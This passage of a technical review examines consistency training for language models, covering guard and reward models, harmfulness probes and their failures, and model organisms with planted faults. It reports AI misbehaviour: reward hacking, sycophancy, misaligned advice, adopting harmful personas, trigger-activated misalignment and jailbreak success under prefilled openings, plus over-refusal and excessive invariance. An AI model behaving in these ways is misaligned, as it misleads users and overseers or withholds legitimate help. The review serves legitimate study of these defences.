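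One of the paper's examples contains such an error. The original text is "Don't let anyone in", and the supposed paraphrase is "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard 3 8B gave them safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards, which the paper presents as an improvement in stability. But "unauthorized" changes who should be kept out, and the second sentence is ordinary security advice. The trained guard rates it unsafe because 0.44 is below the cut-off of 0.5, so greater consistency has probably made this answer worse.

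Pinneri and Louizos did not test deliberate changes of meaning. Their guard became more accurate on labelled replies, which is some reassurance, because a guard that had stopped distinguishing safe replies from unsafe ones would have done worse. But it could still have become less sensitive to small edits. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal that loss in the classifiers trained with SAFER.

### Reward models

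A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained one to give similar scores to a reply and its paraphrase by minimising

( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

Here r is the model's score for reply y to prompt x, s is that reply's score in the training data, and ỹ is a paraphrase of the reply written by Llama 3 70B. The weight α was 10. The first term keeps the model from giving every reply the same score.

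In the test, the model chooses which of two replies is better, before and after 28 kinds of alteration, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. The table compares the share of correct choices after ordinary training and after training with the added paraphrase term.

| Type of task | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: paraphrase term | Altered: ordinary | Altered: paraphrase term |
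|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The stability clearly extended beyond the training paraphrases. The model was trained on open-ended conversations but also became steadier on mathematics and code. On those reasoning tasks, alterations other than paraphrasing lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 21.9 percentage points and the new model's by 16.6. Paraphrasing lowered the new model's accuracy slightly more than the ordinary model's, by 5.5 points compared with 4.9, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new model had simply memorised paraphrases.

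But accuracy on unaltered tasks fell in every category. On safety tasks, accuracy fell on the altered versions too, so the gap between the two narrowed only because accuracy on the unaltered versions fell more. Wu and colleagues argue that unaltered scores may be inflated because models have overfitted to the standard test. That could explain some of the losses on unaltered tasks, but not the lower accuracy on altered safety tasks, which they suggest is due to the lack of safety examples in the training data.

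Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to select replies or to train a chatbot on the selected replies. A judge model preferred the results from the new reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

They checked their paraphrases only by hand and on a small scale. Like Pinneri and Louizos, they tested changes that should not affect the verdict, and they refer readers to other work for changes of meaning. The drop in accuracy on unaltered examples could mean that the model now misses some real differences between replies, but the results can't confirm that.

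### Do signals inside the model follow meaning?

If a model already represents harmfulness the same way however a request is worded, consistency training only has to make its replies depend on that representation. Researchers look for such a representation with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. They usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

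Early results were encouraging. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions in the activations for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models judged the instructions harmful. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the harmfulness signal was more stable than refusals when instructions vary. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) similarly reports that a harm signal builds up through the middle layers of four model families in a pattern that is stable across paraphrases.

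Those results don't establish that the signal follows meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified most of these harmless requests as harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on one set fell from 99.5% to 20.6%. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests to break the pattern they shared with the harmful ones, accuracy returned to 96.0%. The probe had largely learned how harmful requests in the test collections tend to be phrased.

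*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Probes for five models had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad mixture of harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.70–0.86 on 70 matched pairs. At the original cut-offs, they still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones. The probes were detecting dangerous subjects more than harmful intentions.

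The activations did contain information that could separate the pairs. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs from three of the models, their AUROC was at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and at least 0.93 on two other collections of pairs. But classifiers trained on matched pairs using word counts instead of activations also reached about 0.95 on the first collection. Some of the probes' ability to separate the pairs may therefore come from wording that the pairs had in common.

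### Reworded requests and other languages

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran the largest test on rewordings, with 15 open models. They used harmful requests that were reworded, given a persuasive justification or put in a jailbreak wrapper. They also used harmless requests that had alarming words or the same kinds of wrapper.

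The signal depended heavily on where in the prompt it was read. At the last token of the user's request, it was mostly independent of whether the model would refuse, but it was fragile. Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built on this signal, reached an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.75 for a word-counting classifier given the same 2,000 examples of each class. At the last token before the reply, the signal detected more harm but largely reflected whether the model would refuse, so a monitor that reads it there is likely to miss harmful requests that the model would readily answer.

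The published version of Latent Guard, reading the models' internal signal at the end of the request, caught 23% of the harmful requests. The models themselves refused 32% with the same number of false alarms, which contradicts the idea that the internal signal is more robust than refusal. The 32% is too low, because Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard phrases. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help.

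In a more favourable result, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class handled persuasive justifications better than text-only classifiers in all 15 models. The activations therefore contained information about the request that those classifiers missed, but the probe needed many varied examples to detect it.

A similar pattern appears across languages. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. When the harmless prompts were XSTest questions that resemble harmful ones, the AUROC was still 0.990 in Spanish but fell to 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, the last close to chance.

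Poor translation can't fully explain this. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same translation quality, measured by translating the prompts back into English, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by less than 0.04 in the other two. Balani and Panda could not identify the cause with only nine languages. Part of the cause may be that the model splits words in some languages into many more tokens than in others.

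*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues the opposite, that models recognise harm in these languages but fail to act on it. Part of its evidence comes from probes that were given a few examples from one language with little training data. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, the probe for Gemma did almost as well in other such languages (0.908) as in the language the examples came from (0.912). For Llama, the scores were 0.628 and 0.804. Some models seem to have a usable signal, but Balani and Panda's results suggest that it is too weak in some languages to separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

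### When stability carries over

No experiment described here varied the conditions one at a time, so any explanation of why some results are narrow and others broad is partly inference. The clearest difference is whether the training data contains a surface cue that predicts the target. Every poisonous recipe involved fish, and the harmful requests in standard collections are phrased in a similar way. But in the guard and reward studies, the same generator paraphrased both good and bad replies, so its style did little to predict the correct score. Adding more data doesn't help if the cue stays just as reliable, as the 10,000 good examples without code-related cues illustrate.

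The form of the output probably matters too. A chat model trained on refusals can satisfy the loss by learning a stock opening, but guard and reward models can't because they produce a score. For chat models, training on the model's own replies seems to help. It reduced conditional misbehaviour in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, and OPCT resisted adaptive attacks better than BCT did.

Differences between the tests may also explain part of the contrast. Probes seemed to generalize broadly when testers changed the language or compared harmful prompts with plainly harmless ones, but much less broadly when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. The guard and reward models have passed only the first kind of test, with new styles and new kinds of alteration. A model that had learned only a rule about form would also have passed, if the rule happened to cover pirate talk and typing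 errors.

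## Making the model's existing faults consistent

Because BCT, ACT and OPCT train a model towards its own clean-prompt behaviour, they also copy any fault in that behaviour.

Whether this does harm depends on how often the fault occurs with and without the added text. The rates in this table are invented, and the last column shows the result if training copies clean-prompt behaviour perfectly.

| Kind of fault | Clean prompts | Wrapped prompts before | Wrapped prompts after |
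|---|---|---|---|
| The added text causes it | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| It occurs either way | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The added text prevents it | 50% | 20% | 50% |

A model in the last row might recommend ibuprofen to anyone with a sore knee, but not when the user adds that they take warfarin. Training it to ignore that addition would make it recommend ibuprofen to this user too, despite the risk of bleeding. Irpan and colleagues filtered such cases out of their jailbreak data.

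### Models with planted faults

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested what happens when a model already has a fault before consistency training. They made 108 model organisms, each with one of four faults. For each fault, they trained each of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in five separate runs, and each of two models with 70 billion parameters in one run.

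- Reward hacking means satisfying a scoring rule without doing the task, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests.
- Emergent misalignment, or bad behaviour on unrelated topics, came from training on risky financial advice.
- The spurious correlation was a rule that a restaurant review is positive if it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy came from about 20 maths examples in which the user suggested a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.

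Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Only BCT and ACT train directly on changed prompts, though a third method, multi-view consistency, does so in part. In that method, the model answers a question once plainly, once with step-by-step reasoning, and once in a structured data format. The plain answer becomes a training example only if it agrees with at least one of the others.

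The remaining four methods use repeated sampling or self-review, so their results provide little evidence about rephrasing. Self-confidence draws three replies and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Diverse decoding generates three replies in different ways and uses a separate model to choose one. In self-refinement the model improves its own draft, and in self-rewarding it puts its own score before its reply.

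The paper reports 602 runs in total, counting 80 for BCT and ACT combined, but its detailed tables list 80 for each, which would make the total 682.

### What BCT and ACT did to each fault

The starting rates below are averages over the model organisms. The other columns give the average change in percentage points and, in brackets, how many of 20 runs reduced the fault.

| Fault | Starting rate | Change under BCT | Change under ACT |
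|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −48.5 (19) | −55.2 (20) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.5 (19) | −17.2 (19) |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −13.2 (14) | +9.5 (6) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +10.0 (7) | +18.8 (2) |

Both methods nearly always reduced the first two faults. The rise in sycophancy under ACT was also too consistent to be chance, but the rise under BCT could be chance (p = 0.26).

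The spurious correlation bears most directly on whether consistency training teaches shortcuts, and the two methods moved it in opposite directions. Neither result is statistically significant. A fair coin tossed 20 times splits 14 to 6, or more unevenly, about 12% of the time. The models also had this shortcut before the experiment began, so we can't use it to estimate how often consistency training creates a new one, such as refusing whenever a wrapper is present.

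The large falls in the other faults may be partly due to damage to the models. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the models averaged 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT. The size of the loss is uncertain, because runs of the other five methods averaged about 52% when grouped by method, while the same number of runs averaged about 33% when grouped by model. Still, a model that can barely answer exam questions may also be unable to exploit a scoring rule.

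The wrapper for emergent misalignment was a remark that the user is "willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns". The models had learned their bad advice from prompts with this remark, so their replies without it were probably safer training targets. But a client's appetite for risk should affect financial advice, so a model that learned to ignore the remark would be excessively invariant. A test of general misbehaviour wouldn't detect this.

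### When choosing the best reply strengthens a fault

Several of the other methods generate a few replies and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a fault more common. Let S be a reply's score, and let M be 1 if the reply shows the fault and 0 otherwise. For a given prompt, define

η(s) = P( M = 1 | S = s )

Let η(s) be the share of replies with score s that show the fault. In Proposition 3.2, the method draws k replies independently and keeps the one with the highest score. If η(s) never falls as s rises, the chosen reply is at least as likely to show the fault as a single random reply, and that likelihood never falls as k grows. If η(s) never rises with s, the chosen reply is at most as likely to show the fault, and that likelihood never rises as k grows.

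The proof starts from the fact that the highest of k scores is at most t only if all k scores are:

P( S_max ≤ t ) = P( S ≤ t )ᵏ ≤ P( S ≤ t )

So the chosen reply, which has the highest score, tends to score higher than a random reply. Each reply's fault rate is the average of η over the distribution of its score. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen reply's fault rate is at least as high as a random reply's.

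Suppose half of a model's replies get a high score and 60% of those show the fault, while 40% of the low-scoring half do. A random reply then shows the fault 50% of the time. The best of three has a low score only if all three do, which happens one time in eight, so its fault rate is

⅞ × 60% + ⅛ × 40% = 57.5%

The rate can't exceed 60%, however large k is. So if η is nearly flat, choosing by score can hardly change how often the fault appears in the training examples.

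### Why the data point elsewhere

In most cases Africa and Mani measured, η varied by less than 10 percentage points. Yet diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, which is more than such small variation could explain. The proposition also doesn't cover BCT and ACT, which don't choose between replies.

Training on a single reply worked about as well as training on the best of several. In Llama 3.1 8B, self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22% with one candidate reply and not at all with eight. The source of the replies mattered more. Replacing half of the training targets with replies from another 8B model increased the reduction from 20% to 39%, while using replies from a 70B model shrank it from 25% to 2%. These must be relative changes, because the starting rate in this experiment was only 22.8%.

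Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training distribution. They define its size as

Δ = E[ KL( Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x) ) ]

P is the model's usual distribution of replies to prompt x, Q is the distribution of the replies used as targets, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fine-tuning on targets from Q pulls the model towards Q, whether or not anyone selected the best ones. This definition doesn't fit the single-candidate result very well, because those targets are the model's own replies and differ from its usual ones mainly because of the sampling settings. The new prompts may matter as much, since further training on them could weaken the effect of the narrow training that planted the fault. Africa and Mani describe a complete causal account as an open question.

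In a control experiment, the model wrote one reply to each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and then trained on those replies with no scoring or filtering. This self-training reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8 points. Three of the five sampling and review methods did no better on reward hacking. BCT reduced reward hacking by about 34 points more than self-training in matched comparisons, so training on the model's own replies doesn't account for most of BCT's effect.

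The control lowered average sycophancy by only 0.7 points. Self-confidence and multi-view consistency raised it by 4.2 points each, self-rewarding by 6.0 and self-refinement by 7.8, while diverse decoding lowered it by 1.7. Africa and Mani therefore attribute the rise in sycophancy to selection and scoring. But the two methods with the largest increases do not choose between candidates in the main experiments, and η was nearly flat for sycophancy as well. In matched comparisons, only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control (p = 0.042). The results suggest that self-training alone didn't increase sycophancy, but it is unclear why most of the other methods did.

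### Ordinary chat models and the opposite result

The rise in sycophancy occurred mostly in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The five sampling and review methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The risk may therefore be lower for developers who train a finished chat model, although this comparison did not include BCT or ACT.

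Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT made chat models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. An ordinary chat model's replies to clean prompts are mostly free of sycophancy, so training copies good behaviour. The model organisms were already sycophantic, often even in their replies to clean prompts.

That is plausible for a fault that appears on clean prompts, but it doesn't fit the paper's example of a sycophancy pair well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, and the wrapped version adds the user's wrong answer, 14. If the model answers the clean prompt correctly, copying that answer should reduce sycophancy. The loss of ability may better explain the rise in sycophancy under ACT, since a model that can no longer work out the divisor can't correct a user who gets it wrong.

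Africa and Mani also propose a broader rule that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, whereas reward hacks varied widely. When an 8B and a 70B model answered the same prompts, their replies diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, a fault could differ between two models and still be stable in each when prompts are reworded.

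Results from the 70B models suggest that reward hacking cannot simply be classed as brittle when applying the rule. In these models, the sampling and review methods raised reward hacking by an average of 23 points, and none of the ten runs reduced it. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models carry out such hacks more coherently. The reversal is only a preliminary finding because each model had just one planted version of the fault.

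### Matching attention and other internal signals

Gautam and colleagues studied faults that models have without anyone planting them, and added two methods that resemble ACT. One matches attention, and the other matches activations in the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The MLP variant minimises

L_MLP = mean over layers and tokens of ( 1 − cos( h_w, h_c ) )

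Here h_w and h_c are the activations for the same token in the wrapped and clean prompts. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. The developer freezes the MLP weights, so training can lower the loss only by changing what attention passes to the MLPs.

The attention variant compares how each attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and stays finite even when one gives zero weight to a token and the other does not.

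On held-out sycophancy questions, the attention variant removed about 98% of the effect of the user's suggestion, slightly more than ACT. The MLP variant removed about 81%, far more than BCT. The attention variant was also the only method to reduce average attack success on ClearHarm, from 35% to 27%. But it raised attack success on Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%. The model can't have copied this fault from its answers to clean prompts, because the training data included only requests that it refused when asked plainly.

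### Training on one fault changes others

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that Google's Gemma and Gemini models express growing distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues treated the rejections as a wrapper and used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to reply as calmly after them as it did when it first saw the question. They rejected the model's answers up to 20 times per conversation, whether or not the answers were right. On maths puzzles, the share of twentieth-turn replies that a judge rated as highly distressed fell from 89% to zero.

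They then tested whether training against one fault affected others in the same model. The sycophancy column shows how much of the original effect of a user's suggestion remained, and the frustration column shows the judge's average score on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the model fulfilled harmful requests when an attacker supplied the first words of its reply.

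| Training | Sycophancy remaining | Frustration | Effect of a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.50 | 52 |
| Sycophancy, MLP variant | 4% | 5.91 | 34 |
| Jailbreaks, BCT | 42% | 0.81 | 34 |
| Calm under rejection, BCT | 94% | 0.54 | 40 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the two faults share a structure, in which confident but misleading text leads the model to respond badly. But the same training did not make this model more resistant to jailbreaks, so the drop in sycophancy did not come from a general habit of refusing under pressure.

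Ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of the change. In the calm-training experiments, the researchers also trained a copy of Gemma on ordinary instructions. Its resistance to suggested answers on multiple-choice questions rose from 65% to 74%, compared with 71% after calm training, partly because it more often gave a readable answer. The transfer table has no such control and covers only one model. In a post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" the strongest interventions for the table.

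### Did calm training weaken refusals?

The paper contradicts itself on its most striking example of harmful transfer. According to the main text and the researchers' later summary post, calm training raised jailbreak success on ClearHarm from 0.49 to 0.87, because a model that had learned to stay engaged under pressure also stayed engaged with dangerous requests. The appendix, however, gives the same two numbers as the share of attacks the model refused. Shah also reports them as refusal rates in *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion* and welcomes the result as an improvement.

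The second reading is more credible because the appendix reports refusal rates for all six versions of the model on 179 prompts, including 65% for the version trained on ordinary instructions, and discusses which differences are statistically significant. If 87% is the refusal rate, calm training cut attack success to about 13%, and the two measures are probably mixed up in the main table.

Other harms are less disputed. Sycophancy training with the MLP variant made Gemma more frustrated, as the table shows. Calm training with BCT made it easier to mislead with a bad argument in the prompt, raising that bias by 14.4 points. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to engage politely with alternative views when it should have pushed back.

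Calm training had worse results when it matched internal signals. ACT and the attention and MLP variants raised frustration on the maths puzzles from 4.50 to between 5.31 and 6.11, and lowered refusals on ClearHarm from 49% to between 34% and 39%. These methods need a counterpart in the clean prompt for each token they match. Here the clean prompt contained only the question, so the tokens in the model's rejected answer and the user's rejection had no counterpart. Many internal states could therefore satisfy the loss without making the model calm.

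### Ignoring harmless roles

A list of individually harmless biographical facts can lead a model to answer as the person they describe. With the longest lists, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model answered as harmful figures such as Hitler 93% of the time and as harmless ones such as Marie Curie 97% of the time. Gautam and colleagues used only facts about Hitler to train the model to answer as it would without the facts.

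BCT and the MLP variant both reduced role adoption to zero for all 44 figures, including the harmless ones. BCT trained on facts about Gandhi did the same, so the model had learned to ignore biographical facts in general. This protects well against the attack, but it is excessive invariance if a user wants the model to speak as Marie Curie.

The MLP variant also made the model's replies for harmless figures less aligned with human values. A judge scored replies to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, with 100 meaning fully aligned. The average score for harmless figures fell from 90 to 60 under the MLP variant but rose to 100 under BCT. Under the MLP variant, each of the 20 harmless figures scored exactly 60, which suggests the model gave much the same reply every time. Under the attention variant, the model still adopted harmless roles about half the time, and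 the average score was 98, but it also kept adopting harmful roles about half the time.

### Copying good behaviour over a trigger

Training a model to copy its behaviour on clean prompts is useful when the fault appears only with a known cue. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, for example, misbehaviour came back when the prompt included the training instructions. Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, used BCT to stop such an instruction from bringing misbehaviour back.

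Gautam and Shah fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice about extreme sports, with an instruction that described the harmful trait. Without the instruction, the models almost never gave misaligned answers to general questions. With it, they did so 28.9–40.4% of the time. Gautam and Shah then collected about 200 of each model's replies without the instruction, added the instruction back to the prompts, and trained the model for one pass to give the same replies. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero with the instruction and stayed there without it. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced misaligned answers only partly.

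The effect extended to other wordings. At most 3% of answers were misaligned when the instruction was paraphrased or given indirectly, such as by asking the model to talk like a sports professional and skip the disclaimers. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave similar results, except when the prompt told them outright to be malicious and evil.

This worked where thousands of good examples had failed in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, probably because the BCT examples contained the cue. The developer therefore has to know the cue or something close to it.

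The clean replies also have to be good. In a second version, Gautam and colleagues first discarded replies that a judge rated poorly, which left about 126 of the 200. Both versions removed the trigger equally well on the general test questions, but the unfiltered version also trained the models to repeat the 74 or so poor replies.

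## Training and testing on pairs that differ in meaning

BCT, ACT and OPCT mostly train on pairs of prompts that should get the same reply. The main proposed fix for excessive invariance is to add pairs in which a small edit changes the right answer, and to require the model's answer to change too.

### A loss that rules out the constant answer

Let x be a prompt, x⁺ a version with the same meaning, and x⁻ a version with a different right answer. A combined loss is

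L = E[ d( f(x), f(x⁺) ) ] + λ E[ max( 0, m − d( f(x), f(x⁻) ) ) ]

The first term pulls the outputs for x and x⁺ together. The second term pushes the outputs for x and x⁻ apart until they differ by at least the margin m, and then becomes zero. λ sets the weight of the second term.

For the ibuprofen questions, f is the probability that the model answers yes, d is the difference between two such probabilities, m is 0.8, and λ is 1. The last column shows a separate loss for wrong answers, which is the average −log of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

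| Model | "Can I… warfarin?" | "May I… warfarin?" | "Can I… vitamin D?" | Pull | Push | Wrong-answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Always says no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.03 |
| Changes with the wording | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Reversed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

The model that always says no gets a perfect score on the pull term but a penalty of 0.8 on the push term. A model that recommends ibuprofen with warfarin and warns against vitamin D gets a perfect score on both terms, even though both answers are wrong. The combined loss only requires the answers to differ, so a developer still needs to penalize wrong ones.

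If the developer has correct answers to both questions, that penalty may be enough without an explicit push term. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* fixed its always-yes model this way, which worked because its questions had different answers. A push term is more useful when someone knows that an edit matters but has not written the correct answers. It may also help when the model initially represents the two questions too similarly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' hidden states group prompts by shared words rather than by meaning, which would place the warfarin and vitamin D questions too close together at the start of training.

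Balanced adversarial training and the contrastive stage that Lu and colleagues add before refusal training both use losses of this kind. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method, GOAL, which also separates harmful prompts from wrongly refused ones inside the model. GOAL weights each pair by how far its similarity is from a target, so pairs that have already reached the target stop affecting training.

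### Tests built from small edits

Researchers used pairs that differ in meaning for testing before they used them to train chat models. *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) proposed two tests that compare a model's outputs before and after an edit. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should have a predictable effect. For example, if someone adds "You are lame" to the complaint, the model should not rate it as more positive. Neither test needs a correct label for the original text.

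Google's commercial service for rating opinions failed the directional test in 34.6% of cases. BERT, trained to spot duplicate questions, was 91% accurate on the standard test. Yet it treated questions about eating before 10pm and eating after 10pm as duplicates in 98% of cases, and it failed to recognise 69% of simple paraphrases as duplicates. A model that looks accurate can therefore miss changes in meaning and also be misled by changes in wording.

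In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit existing test examples by hand. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one example, and the edits usually change the right answer. For instance, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency", which changed the word that "with" attaches to from "talks" to "demanded".

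A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets the original and every edited version right. A model that always gives the same answer fails any set that contains two different right answers. On sentences like the one about the commanders, a leading parser had a contrast consistency of 17.3%. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, a model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones, and its contrast consistency was 39%.

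The edited questions were not simply harder. When Gardner and colleagues tested people on four of the ten collections, scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. The researchers warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a model's faults but can't show that it would handle edits nobody thought of.

### Training on edited examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used the same idea for training. They paid workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little else as possible. For example, a worker might change "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes. The results for one small network were as follows.

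| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The benefit comes from the words the workers leave unchanged. If they rewrite a favourable review of a horror film as an unfavourable one, the word "horror" appears once with each label and so no longer predicts either.

These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the combined set contained about twice as many reviews and the same group of workers edited both the training and test reviews. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports a fairer comparison on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones,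 and it sometimes made models less robust to difficult examples.

### Features that nobody edited

Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, and their explanation is the main objection to this fix. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza. An editor makes the statement "The two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking", though changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. The word "two" appears in one true statement and one false one, like the word "horror" in the film reviews, so a model can learn from this pair to pay attention to verbs and ignore numbers.

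Their mathematical version uses a label y that is +1 or −1 and a feature whose average value is yμ. An edit reverses the label but leaves this feature alone, so the edited copy has the label −y and the same feature value. Averaged over the two copies, the label times the feature is

½ ( y · yμ ) + ½ ( −y · yμ ) = 0

A feature that nobody edited no longer predicts the label, and the best linear model gives it no weight. The developer wants this for misleading features, but it also happens to relevant ones. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple case, the edited data does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal, measured by the squared size of μ.

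They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples. The baseline used only ordinary examples. In each of the other runs, half the examples were ordinary and the other half were versions of them made with one kind of edit.

| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: changed numbers | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
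| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words helped with inserted words but lowered scores on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, did less harm. With the number of examples fixed, models also did better on a different collection of sentence pairs when the training data covered more kinds of edit. Training on one kind of edit doesn't always hurt performance on others. On a set of yes-or-no questions, where edited examples made up only a small part of the data, training on replaced words improved accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%.

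Editors' habits can also create new shortcuts. People often make a statement false by adding "not", so the edited data linked negation to contradiction more strongly than the original data did. On test examples where that link was misleading, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

The same could happen with medical questions. If every different-meaning pair swaps one drug for another, the patient's age and the dose appear equally often with each answer. The model could then learn to distinguish warfarin from vitamin D while ignoring whether someone takes one tablet or ten. Larger models may be less prone to this because they start with more knowledge, but a developer should still vary the edits and reserve some kinds of edits for testing.

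### Reward models that respond to quality

The closest published match to the combined loss is Crome, a method for training reward models (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*). A language model lists the qualities that make a reply good, such as accuracy, and then rewrites replies to improve or worsen one of these qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

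To test invariance, the researchers attach two replies to an unrelated question. Neither reply answers that question, so the reward model should score them equally, regardless of length or formatting. The researchers use this method instead of paraphrasing because a paraphrase may accidentally change the content.

If Δ is the difference between the scores of two replies, the loss is

L = − Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

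The function σ turns the difference in scores, Δ, into a probability that the first reply is better. The first sum covers pairs with a better and a worse reply, and the second covers ties. (The paper prints an extra minus sign in the second term, which would reward large differences between tied replies.) A model that gives every reply the same score has Δ = 0, which is ideal for ties but gives a loss of 0.69 on every other pair. With Δ = 3 in favour of the better reply, that loss falls to 0.05. If the model also has Δ = 3 on a tie, perhaps because one reply is longer, the loss on the tie is 1.55 instead of 0.69.

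On RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better reply, Crome raised the average accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8%, and its accuracy on safety from 77.5% to 87.1%. It also beat RRM, an earlier method for reducing shortcuts, on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless alteration. The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained with a paraphrase term alone became less accurate on unaltered examples in every category. The comparison isn't clean, because the starting models and data differed, but the results are what one would expect if training a model to respond to real differences protects its accuracy.

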